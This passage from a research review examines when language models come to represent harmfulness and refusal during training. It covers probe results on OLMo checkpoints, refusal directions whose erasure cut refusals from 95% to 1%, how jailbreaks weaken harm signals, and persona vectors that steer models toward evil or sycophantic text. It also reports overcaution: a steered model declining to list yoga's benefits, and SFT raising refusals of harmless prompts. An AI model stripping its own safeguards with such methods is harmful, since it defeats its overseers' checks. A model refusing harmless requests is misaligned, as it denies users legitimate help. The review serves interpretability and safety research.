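Even on the cleaned sets, a model could improve without understanding which requests are harmful. "Bomb" appears in the harmful version of a request and "bread" in the harmless one, so the model could simply learn that the dangerous words in AdvBench resemble those in BeaverTails. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, is a stricter test because it pairs harmful and harmless questions that share the same alarming words, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process.

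Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest for four finished base models and tested the probes on kinds of prompt they weren't trained on. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, versus 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. So even before post-training, these models represent something about harm beyond a prompt's wording.

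The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, an independent collection, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. So even at the end of pretraining, the probes respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful. Tsatsos did not test intermediate checkpoints, so the results don't show when models begin to distinguish harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful.

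### How the harm directions settle

Maruyama and Pace also compared the directions of the seven categories with one another and with the general harm direction. The cosines with the general direction changed sharply within roughly the first thousand steps and stayed nearly flat for the rest of pretraining. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse form a fairly tight group. Discrimination and hate speech are further out, and privacy is the furthest. Some of this pattern already exists in the untrained model, where it can only come from the prompts.

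Part of the similarity also follows from the way the directions are built. Every category's direction is its own average minus an average of Alpaca prompts:

v_i = a_i − s and v_j = a_j − s

Two unrelated categories of harm can look closely related because both directions are measured from the same harmless average. Suppose that the harmful averages a_i and a_j and the harmless average s were vectors of length 1, all at right angles. The directions v_i = a_i − s and v_j = a_j − s would each have length √2, and their dot product would be s·s = 1, so their cosine would be 0.5. The differences between categories, such as the distance of privacy from the rest, are therefore more informative than their overlap.

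*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoids this problem. Reblitz-Richardson trained separate probes for six kinds of moral content, including care, fairness and loyalty, in OLMo-2 1B, and paired each moral sentence with its own matched neutral sentence. The six probe directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts built the same way. This arrangement formed early in pretraining, before the probes reached their best accuracy. Categories of harm could plausibly also share a component while remaining distinct, though the OLMo 3 cosines alone can't establish how large that component is.

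The average activations for the seven harm categories shifted most at the same few checkpoints, as did the average for harmless prompts, which suggests that training was reorganising the whole activation space. Early in pretraining, the variance of activations within each group also fell by several orders of magnitude. Maruyama and Pace found that the lengths of the directions rose early, shrank, and settled by about steps 100,000 to 200,000. A probe's score can rise during these changes because the groups have become more compact, without the model learning anything specific to harm.

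This compression may also explain an odd result from their control experiment, in which they shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.51, about chance, as expected, but at later checkpoints single runs scored far above or below that. A random split rarely puts equal numbers of harmful prompts on each side, so the difference in means contains a small component of the true harm direction, with either sign. Once the groups are compact, there is little noise to hide that component. A single run with shuffled labels is therefore a poor control late in training.

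The directions kept rotating after their lengths had stabilized. Maruyama and Pace compared the general harm direction between every pair of checkpoints and found three blocks of checkpoints within which the direction stayed similar: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training. Uneven spacing between checkpoints can create such blocks artificially, but some of the boundaries fell where the spacing was even.

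In every category, the largest change came between the base model and the SFT model, and it mostly persisted through DPO and the final model. Privacy and hate speech also moved closer to general harm during SFT. The comparison has no checkpoints from within SFT, so it can't show whether the change was sudden or spread over the whole stage.

### One kind of harm or 55?

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, reached a different conclusion about how kinds of harm relate. They trained probes for 55 narrow categories, such as employment scams, data theft and racial hate, in the finished Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the probe vectors. If the vectors have equal length, this requires an average cosine of about 0.95 between pairs, so the probes were nearly identical.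 The probes in Qwen2-7B-Instruct were also similar, but less so.

The two studies' findings could be compatible, since they used different models, and Shah and colleagues read the output of the attention step while Maruyama and Pace read the residual stream. But the 55 directions may also be nearly identical because of the data. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, all from one collection, and ten Alpaca prompts. Any difference in style between the two collections would be the same for all 55 categories, and a probe could use it to separate the prompts without learning much about scams or weapons.

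Two of Shah and colleagues' own results suggest this. The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but only 65% accurate on prompts from new collections (60% for probes on the residual stream). The ten words that most strongly triggered the weapons probe included "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". The finding of separate categories in OLMo 3 is better supported because it rests on 100 times as many prompts per category, though it has the same weakness of taking all its harmless prompts from one source.

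### From which checkpoint can a direction steer?

A direction that only tracks which words appear should be of little use for steering, so steering is another way to estimate when the concept forms. Maruyama and Pace took directions from six checkpoints and added them to layer 15 of the final Instruct model at strengths from −2 to 2, with positive values pushing towards harmfulness. A language model then classified each answer as a refusal, a coherent reply or nonsense. Half the test questions were harmful and half harmless, and the Instruct model refused about 31% of them without steering.

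The earliest directions mostly produced nonsense, and rescaling them to suit the size of the model's activations did not make them control refusal reliably. From about step 100,000, small pushes along the directions changed the refusal rate predictably while the answers stayed coherent. Directions from after SFT had a much stronger effect.

Step 100,000 is a rough date because the experiment used only six checkpoints. The experiment applied all the directions to the finished model, so it shows only when the harm direction became close enough to its final position to work there. An earlier checkpoint might have had a different harm direction that could steer that checkpoint. Testing this with refusals would be difficult because a base model hardly refuses anything. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that OLMo has a working refusal direction by supervised fine-tuning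 (SFT), but that the direction has a negligible effect in the base model.

Adding the direction pushed refusals close to 100% in some cases, while subtracting it lowered them only modestly. The starting rate of 31% explains some of this difference, because it could rise by 69 percentage points but fall by only 31. That limit doesn't explain why most refusals remained after subtraction.

Maruyama and Pace suggest that harmfulness is only one of several inputs to refusal, citing Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. For example, a model might refuse whenever its warning signals add up to more than 5. A harmless prompt starts at 0, so adding 6 to the harm signal causes a refusal. A harmful prompt might have 6 from the harm signal and another 6 from other cues, such as phrasing typical of requests the model learned to refuse. Subtracting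 6 removes the harm signal, but the model still refuses because the other cues add up to 6.

Shah and colleagues' removal experiment fits this account. Removing the dominant harm direction from Llama's activations barely changed the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts, which went from 89% to 91%. Steering along the same direction had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate of one automated jailbreak attack from 94% to 50%. However, the calculation that yields this direction doesn't determine which end represents harm, so the model may have become safer because its activations indicated more harm, as in OLMo 3, or because they indicated less.

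### What a single layer can hide

Layer 15 was the best layer in the final model, but it may not have been the best at step 1,000 or for every category. The method of choosing it adds some uncertainty, because vocabulary alone can produce a high AUROC, so the layer with the highest score may not be the one that represents meaning most clearly. When Tsatsos chose a layer for the base model Llama-3.1-8B, the result ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which kinds of prompt he used.

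The depth at which harm shows up also differs by category. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) computed a separate harm direction at every layer of four finished chat models, including one from the OLMo 2 family. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful prompts had almost no component along these directions in roughly the first eight layers. The component then grew through the middle of the network and was largest near the end, while for harmless prompts it stayed close to zero. The component passed a set threshold at about layer 7 for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, but only at about layer 19 for social stereotypes. If OLMo 3 is similar, layer 15 is late enough to catch some kinds of harm but too early for others, which might partly explain why discrimination and hate speech look different from violence there.

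A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones even when the component that distinguishes them is tiny, as long as the difference is consistent. This is how first-layer probes can do well in Wang and colleagues' tests while Mohammad and Bayazıt find so little in the early layers.

Testing a single layer gives only an upper bound on when a model begins to represent harmfulness. If a well-controlled test finds the concept at layer 15 at some checkpoint, the model represents it by then, but the concept may have been readable at another layer at earlier checkpoints where the layer 15 test failed.

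### The date that survives the controls

The original scores on BeaverTails and Alpaca are high from step 0, so they can't show when a model begins to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Scores on the cleaned test sets rise during pretraining, which shows that something develops then, but the rise is gradual and no single step stands out.

The closest thing to a controlled date comes from a study of moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson tested probes on OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 training steps up to step 36,000. From about step 1,000, probes could separate sentences that differed in one morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted". A harder set used mild words whose moral meaning depends on the rest of the sentence, as when someone lies to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Probes began to succeed on this set at about step 5,000, with a range of 4,000 to 7,000 over four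 runs. To check that the probes were not just memorising the mild words, Reblitz-Richardson trained them on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of those words.

Step 5,000 in that run corresponds to roughly 10 billion tokens, which OLMo 3 7B would have processed by about step 2,500. The comparison is loose, because the models differ in size and judging whether an act is wrong is a different task from recognising a harmful request. Still, it makes it plausible that OLMo 3 represents some harm-related meaning, beyond vocabulary, within the first one percent of pretraining. A direction that can steer the finished model is available by about step 100,000, or roughly 420 billion tokens. No experiment has yet shown when models learn to tell a harmful request from a harmless one that uses the same alarming words, although running XSTest on the OLMo 3 checkpoints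 would test this directly.

Any such date would also depend on the training data. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. They varied when they introduced safety material, such as refusals and harmful text rewritten with explanations of the danger. The earlier they introduced it, the better a probe on the finished model could separate safe from harmful text, though the effect was slight unless the data also included tags marking harmful passages. Models that got the material earlier also saw more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

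## What does safety training add to produce refusal?

A base model can represent a request as harmful yet rarely refuse it. After post-training, the same model refuses most harmful requests. Researchers have tried to find out what changes during post-training, and two of their main results seem to contradict each other.

### Is there a refusal direction before safety training?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, has a single direction that controls refusal. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Erasing it from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list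 the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues checked whether safety training creates the refusal direction. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through four base models and compared the activations with the direction from the matching chat model. Cosine similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

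The OLMo checkpoints seem to show the opposite. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (August 2026), Andrey Labunets computed a new direction for OLMo 2 1B after each stage of training and counted how many refusals disappeared when it was erased. In the base model, almost none did. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the test prompts, and erasing the direction removed some of those refusals. Erasing it removed considerably more after DPO and RLVR, although the direction had hardly changed since SFT.

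Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Arditi and colleagues compared directions but did not test whether the refusal direction affects the base models' behaviour. Base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts, so their activations could line up with the chat model's direction even if no later layer turned that difference into a refusal. Labunets tested behaviour, but on a base model that rarely refuses. If a model refuses two prompts in 100, erasing a direction that fully controls refusal can remove only those two refusals.

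Other base models refuse more often. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post, reports that the base models it covers refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction controlled refusals both before and after chat training. This was not true of LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. It can't have learned from ChatGPT's refusals, whereas newer base models may have. The prompt also affects how often base models refuse. A reader's comment on the post describes a base model that refused every harmful request when the prompt introduced the speaker as an AI assistant.

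Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, moved refusal directions between base and post-trained models. The post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the reverse transfer worked poorly.

| Study | Direction from | Tested in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | chat model | base model, similarity only | harmful prompts line up with it |
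| *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* | base model | base model | almost no effect on refusals, which were already rare |
| *Base LLMs refuse too* | chat model | base model | can cause or remove refusals |
| Du and colleagues | base model | post-trained model | limited effect |

A simplified example shows how these results could fit together. Suppose a model's activation has two numbers, where the first represents harm and the second makes refusal words more likely. In the base model, harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by (2, 0). After safety training, they differ by (2, 2). The cosine between these directions is 0.71, so the base model's harmful prompts line up well with the chat model's direction. Adding (2, 2) to the base model raises the refusal number directly. Adding (2, 0) to the chat model raises only the harm number, so its effect on refusal depends on how well later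 layers convert harm into refusal. This would also explain why, in OLMo 3, directions from late pretraining could steer the finished model, but directions from after SFT steered it much more strongly.

### Why refusal ends up in one direction

Labunets also offers an explanation for why a single direction controls so much. Refusals in training data often begin with the same token, such as the "I" in "I'm sorry". For a harmful prompt whose target answer begins with token r, the loss on that token is −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability the model gives it. The gradient of this loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

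g = −w_r + Σ_k p_k w_k

Here w_k is the output vector for token k. The model multiplies this vector with the activation to get the token's score. Training moves activations roughly against the gradient, so towards w_r and away from the output vectors of the tokens the model currently expects. If every refusal starts with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts, whether about weapons or fraud, towards the same vector.

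Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the part that lies along their strongest shared direction. It is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 for 80 refusals that all start with "I" and 16 for 80 refusals divided equally among 16 first tokens. In OLMo 2 1B, the activations for 60 harmful prompts, measured from the average for harmless prompts, had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

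Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, varying the number of different opening words in the refusals from one to 16. In each case, Labunets chose the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the prompts. With more varied openings, the activations spread over more directions, and erasing a single direction removed fewer refusals. The single refusal direction may therefore result partly from the uniform wording of refusals. The evidence comes from one small model, and Labunets did not test whether erasing several directions at once would remove the refusals produced by the more varied training.

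### Separating recognition from refusal writing

A difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts mixes the recognition of harm with whatever produces the refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families (1 to 27 billion parameters) with their instruction-tuned versions.

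Each layer adds one update to the residual stream from its attention step and another from its feed-forward step, the "MLP" of the title. To measure recognition, Weng and colleagues trained a linear probe on each update to separate harmful from harmless prompts. To measure refusal, they applied the model's own output step to the residual stream partway through the network. This gives a score z_k(h) for every token k, as if the model had to answer from the activation h immediately. They then compared a set R of words typical of refusals with a set C of words typical of compliance:

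RES(h) = log Σ_{k in R} exp z_k(h) − log Σ_{k in C} exp z_k(h)

This refusal evidence score is the logarithm of a ratio, the total probability of the refusal words divided by that of the compliance words. The refusal writing score of an update is the change it causes:

RWS = RES(after the update) − RES(before the update)

Finally, they subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones:

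ΔRWS = mean RWS(harmful) − mean RWS(harmless)

Suppose a feed-forward update raises the evidence score from 1 to 4 on harmful prompts and from −2 to −1 on harmless ones. Its writing scores are these increases, 3 and 1, and ΔRWS is their difference, 2. Without the subtraction, an update that promoted refusal words on every prompt would look like a response to harm.

The probes could already detect harmful prompts in the base models, and their AUROC did not systematically rise after post-training. In all 36 models, harm was easier to detect from attention updates than from feed-forward updates, especially in early layers. Adding the attention updates to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate there, while adding the feed-forward updates made almost no difference. The feed-forward updates may mostly repeat information already in the stream, since the attention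 output is added first.

Refusal writing changed much more. Summed over all layers, the feed-forward updates' ΔRWS rose in all 18 pairs, while that of the attention updates rose in 12. Three other measures changed as well:

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive feed-forward writing in the final quarter of layers (median) | 23.01% | 63.86% |
| Negative writing relative to positive, feed-forward | 0.78 | 0.32 |
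| Positive writing towards refusal words relative to control words, feed-forward | 1.10 | 4.20 |

In the base models, some layers pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts, but others largely cancelled them out. The final quarter of layers made about a quarter of the positive contributions, as expected if these were spread evenly across layers. The feed-forward layers promoted refusal words barely more than unrelated control words. After post-training, the feed-forward layers pushed mostly in the same direction and strongly favoured refusal words.

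### How firm are these results?

The increase in refusal writing held up in further tests. In the main comparison, only the instruction-tuned models received their usual chat format, so the format could have caused some of the difference. Weng and colleagues therefore gave both versions of six models the same plain text. Feed-forward refusal writing was still higher after post-training in all six pairs. It rose from 1.1 to 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.7 to 1.1 in Qwen3.5-9B. The increase also appeared with three other sets of refusal and compliance words, in all three models tested.

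The move to later layers is less certain. When the text was identical, the final quarter's share rose in two of the six pairs and fell in the other four. The jump from 23% to 64% therefore seems to depend partly on the chat format. The score may also miss refusal information in the middle layers, because the output step does not always reveal it.

The tests on untrained models showed that wording alone can give a probe a high score. If wording also raised the scores behind the recognition result, the probes would have had little room to improve after post-training, even if the models had become better at judging harm. Weng and colleagues paired their harmful prompts with matched harmless ones, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

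They also tested whether recognition and writing are causally connected. In Gemma4-12B, they replaced attention updates for harmless prompts with those from matching harmful prompts, and refusals rose from 14 to 58 in 100. When they also restored the original feed-forward updates in certain later layers, refusals fell back to 16. In Qwen3-8B, refusals rose from 11 to 39, then fell to 14. The attention swap had no such effect in Qwen3.5-9B, and when the models reasoned before answering, it had little effect in any of them.

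In the models where the swap had worked, restoring a random set of later feed-forward updates removed between 30% and 84% of the swap's effect on the refusal score. Restoring the updates from the chosen layers always removed more, but sometimes only slightly more. Many later layers therefore seem to help turn the harm signal into a refusal.

### When the refusal appears in a reasoning model's output

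In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that write out their reasoning before answering, Weng and colleagues could detect a harm signal at every position they checked, though it weakened during the reasoning and recovered just before the answer. The feed-forward layers wrote only a weak refusal signal a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but its median jumped to 16.76 just before the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, it reached 13.94 at the same position.

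The score measures whether the next word is likely to begin a refusal, and in the middle of a reasoning step it usually isn't. A model could therefore settle on refusing early in its reasoning and still score low until the answer starts, so a low score doesn't show that the decision is still open. To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, researchers would have to change the activations at different points in the reasoning and see which changes alter the answer.

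Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, added a harm direction at layer 10 of Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Adding it in a single step made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared before the output. When they added it again for every new token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13% of cases. In this model, the harm signal seems to need to persist while the response is being generated.

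### Harm and refusal as separate directions

Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harm and refusal distinctly. Kompella and Mahajan replicated this in Sarvam-30B. They computed the harm direction from harmful and harmless requests, and the refusal direction from answers in which the model refused or complied. The two directions were almost at right angles in every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10.

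Sarvam-30B complies with some harmful requests in Indian languages that it refuses in English, though it seems to detect the harm in both cases. At layer 11 of 19, the English harm direction had a cosine of about 0.90 with those of the Indian languages, and a probe identified the language correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 99.6% near the input. The change that accompanied refusal was small at this depth and largest in the last layer, where the parts of the model most associated with harm in English hardly overlapped with those for the other languages.

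Weaker detection of harm may still be one reason why refusals fail outside English. The harm direction was nearly the same across languages, but it was about one and a half times as long in English as in the Indian languages, and adding more of it restored many refusals.

A harm signal can also be clear without producing a refusal. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skips some later layers to save computation. A probe halfway through the network detected harm with an AUROC of 0.946. But for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 indicated harm.

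A single later layer can reverse the outcome after harm is readable. Six refusals turned into harmful answers when the model skipped one more layer, and one harmful answer turned into a refusal when the model ran a layer it had skipped. Another 170 refusals did not change, which suggests that most refusals don't depend on any one layer.

### Reading harm late, steering early

Most of the evidence suggests that steering works best at earlier layers, even if the largest contributions to the refusal signal come near the end of the network. In Kompella and Mahajan's layer-by-layer test, adding the harm direction restored refusals in 93% of cases at layer 8 but only 29% at layer 14. The refusal direction, computed where the model outputs its verdict, did not reliably steer the model.

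Li and Harris found something similar when they restored skipped layers while the model processed the prompt. Restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 alone, out of 32, cut harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring the last layer made no difference. One plausible reason is that a change just past the middle lets the remaining layers build a normal refusal, while a late change has to produce the refusal words almost directly.

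Given these results, a large refusal score in a late layer shows where the model forms its output, but the computation that output depends on may happen much earlier.

### Does the training method matter?

Safety training covers several methods, and they don't all produce refusal in the same way. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with each of three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

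The first number in each cell below is the percentage of jailbreak prompts that got a harmful answer. The second is the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
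| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

Ordinary SFT made the models much more likely to refuse harmless prompts but protected them only modestly against jailbreaks. It seems to have taught them to refuse based more on whether a request sounds dangerous than on whether it is. ORPO protected them best, but some of its advantage may come from the data. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, while the SFT models trained on 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless.

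SFT, ORPO and SFT with reasoning each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in all three models. The directions from SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was largest in the later middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, the effect on refusal peaked in late layers for all three methods.

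Steering the SFT version of Qwen3-8B reduced harmful answers by 28.2 percentage points at the layers where the refusal direction was largest, but by only 10.8 points at the layers where swapping activations had the largest effect. As in Sarvam-30B, the best layers for steering were the earlier ones.

The study doesn't cover DPO or reinforcement learning, the two stages that follow SFT in OLMo. In OLMo 2, erasing the refusal direction removed more refusals after those stages, so they may have made the model's behaviour depend more on a direction that SFT had already established. The stages also used different data, so the change can't be attributed to either method.

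### What would a refusal trigger be?

Strengthening the harm signal in the middle layers can cause refusals, but a model can have a clear harm signal and still comply. The signal therefore only partly fits the idea of refusal as a trigger, a component that becomes active when a request is dangerous enough. Refusal writing in the later layers is closer to the behaviour itself, but it may only be the last step of a process that began earlier.

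A jailbreak can disrupt either the model's recognition of harm or the step from recognition to refusal. Weng and colleagues measured how strongly models represented harm and wrote the refusal signal under several kinds of jailbreak. Attacks that disguised the request inside another task left both signals weak. Other attacks left more of the harm signal in place, but the model still wrote little refusal. A monitor that reads the harm signal is therefore more likely to catch the second kind of attack.

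Recognition signals were stronger for harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused than for harmless prompts they answered, but weaker than for harmful prompts. A wrong refusal therefore doesn't require a signal as strong as harmful prompts produce. This would be expected if several cues add up to cause refusal, as the steering results for OLMo 3 also suggested.

Weng and colleagues used both signals, recognition and refusal writing, to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both to a prompt. On jailbreaks that had worked before, the reminders cut the success rate from 96% to 35%, and on harmless prompts that the models had previously refused, they cut the refusal rate from 89% to 56%. The average of these two error rates and the refusal rate on ordinary requests was 30% with both signals, 35% with refusal writing alone and 38% with recognition alone, so each signal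 evidently contains information that the other lacks.

In one of Li and Harris's examples, replacing a single activation made the model open with a refusal but still do the task it was given. The request was for a tutorial on repairing security flaws, and the replacement activation came from a request about exploiting such flaws. The model said it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then explained how to find and repair the flaws.

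The best candidate for a trigger is therefore a learned connection between several harm-related signals and the opening words of a refusal. It spans many layers and has its clearest effect where the answer begins. In OLMo 2 1B, the connection works by the end of SFT. Some other base models have a weaker version before any safety training, perhaps because their pretraining data included refusals by AI assistants. As with the harm directions in OLMo 3, we can't tell how quickly the connection forms without checkpoints from within SFT.

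## When do character traits become steerable?

Models learn to refuse mostly in post-training, but they may acquire traits such as malice or flattery much earlier. Two studies have tried to measure when a trait becomes steerable, and their answers differ by a factor of about 300. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer OLMo 3 7B towards evil, sycophantic and impolite text after 0.22% of pretraining. In *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (2025), She, Li and colleagues could not steer CrystalCoder towards anger until about 68% of the way through training. The studies differ in model, traits and almost every step of the method, and some of She and colleagues' choices could have made their estimate later.

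### How to extract a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method for chat models in 2025. They instructed a model to show a trait, then its opposite, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as a way to control and monitor traits without retraining the model.

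Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had them continue a text about a man called Alex. The text described Alex as either intending to cause harm or having a strong ethical compass, then introduced a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet. Combining twenty situations with five pairs of descriptions gave 100 prompts per trait.

The language model GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept only continuations that passed a threshold of 50 on both scores. They averaged the residual stream at one layer over the generated tokens and took the difference in means between the evil and harmless continuations.

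They steered by adding the vector at the same layer while the model generated text. For evil, sycophantic and impolite, they used layer 16 and made the vector half as long as the average activation in the model they were steering. For humorous, they used layer 20 and made it 0.3 times as long. They measured the effect in 20 new situations that didn't describe Alex's character, subtracting the average trait score without steering from the average score with it.

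The effect is easy to see in an example from 21 billion tokens into training. Given the start of a sentence about Alex's business competitors, the model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

### Each trait has its own date

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 17 checkpoints and found the first usable vectors at step 3,000, after 12.6 billion tokens. The real vectors had effects three to ten times larger than the small effects of random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels.

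Results at single checkpoints are noisy, though. The evil and sycophantic vectors had a statistically significant effect at 12.6 billion tokens but not at 21 billion. A stricter date is the first checkpoint from which the effect stays significant for the rest of pretraining:

| Trait | Effect of the first vector | Significant at all tested checkpoints from | Effect in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
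| Impolite | +16.9 at 12.6 billion tokens | 12.6 billion tokens (0.2%) | +38.1 |
| Evil | +9.7 at 12.6 billion | 29 billion (0.5%) | +16.5 |
| Sycophantic | +12.1 at 12.6 billion | 126 billion (2%) | +16.2 |
| Humorous | +1.2 at 21 billion, not significant | 3 trillion (49%) | +5.3 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that the effect of steering for evil levels off by about 12 billion tokens. Their detailed results put this somewhat later, since the effect doubles to about 20 points at 29 billion tokens and then varies between 10 and 20. Humour barely becomes steerable. The researchers suggest that evil is simple and common online, while humour takes conversational skill that the base model is still acquiring. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often each trait occurs in the training data. They also steered humour less strongly and at a different layer, which may explain part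 of the gap.

The method averages over continuations that show a trait, so it can't detect the trait until the model can write them. At 4.2 billion tokens, the continuations were incoherent for all four traits. At 8.4 billion, those for evil and humour made sense but didn't show the trait, and the others were still incoherent. The figure of 12.6 billion tokens is therefore an upper bound on when the direction formed, and it may better reflect when the model learned to write in character.

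If a model can't yet write stories, researchers can record its activations while it reads text that someone else has written. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, compared this approach with using the model's own stories, which gave more distinct emotion vectors in all seven comparisons. In SmolLM2 1.7B, for example, the average cosine between vectors for different emotions was 0.36 with generated stories and 0.67 with prewritten passages. Generation may not be the whole reason, because Jeong used ten stories but only three passages per emotion, and read the activations at different positions. Even a less distinct vector could help show when a trait becomes steerable, because researchers could extract it from an early checkpoint and test it in a later one that can write.

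### How She and colleagues dated anger

She and colleagues studied CrystalCoder every 15,000 training steps, starting about 7% of the way through training. They first fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly on dialogue, because the base model rarely gave a sensible reply. For instance, it responded to a user's insult with an announcement of a new track by a New Zealand band.

She and colleagues then had ChatGPT write short scenarios for six emotions, such as someone cutting in front of you in a queue for anger, or seeing an old photograph of someone you lost for sadness. Each prompt named an emotion, described a scenario and ended by asking how intense the emotion was. They recorded the activation at the last token, subtracted the two activations in each pair, and normalised the differences. They then took the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary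 most, rather than their average.

To steer, they multiplied this vector by 40 and added it in the top ten layers. ChatGPT then rated the anger in each reply on a scale where 10 represented the steered output of CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned version of the final checkpoint. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and remained hard to control.

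| Step | OLMo 3 study | CrystalCoder study |
|---|---|---|
| Model steered | the checkpoint itself | the checkpoint after brief dialogue training |
| Text for the vector | the model's own continuations, filtered | scenarios written by ChatGPT |
| Activation | average over generated tokens | last token of the prompt |
| Direction | difference in means | first principal component |
| Strength | a fraction of the activation length | a fixed factor of 40 |
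| Layers | one, near the middle | the top ten |
| Score | change from the same checkpoint without steering | anger relative to the final model's steered output |

### Which differences could explain the gap?

Using principal components could delay the date considerably. Suppose every pair's difference has a component of 1 along the true anger direction and a random component with a standard deviation of 2 along an unrelated direction, such as sentence length. The average square is 1 along the anger direction and 4 along the other, so the first principal component is the sentence-length direction. Averaging works much better here because, over 100 pairs, the random component of the mean shrinks to about 2/√100 = 0.2, while the anger component stays at 1. The difference in means therefore has a cosine of about 0.98 with the true direction, compared with 0 for the principal component.

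As training strengthens the anger signal, the principal component will eventually switch to the anger direction. Steering would then seem to start working suddenly, even if the signal had grown gradually. She and colleagues' results fit this account. Early in training, their first component explained little more of the variation than the next few did, and they describe the early vectors as dominated by noise. The vector also changed abruptly around the checkpoint where steering began to work. However, they report that differences in means can produce similar readings across layers and checkpoints, which counts against this explanation. They didn't test whether difference-in-means vectors would have steered the model earlier.

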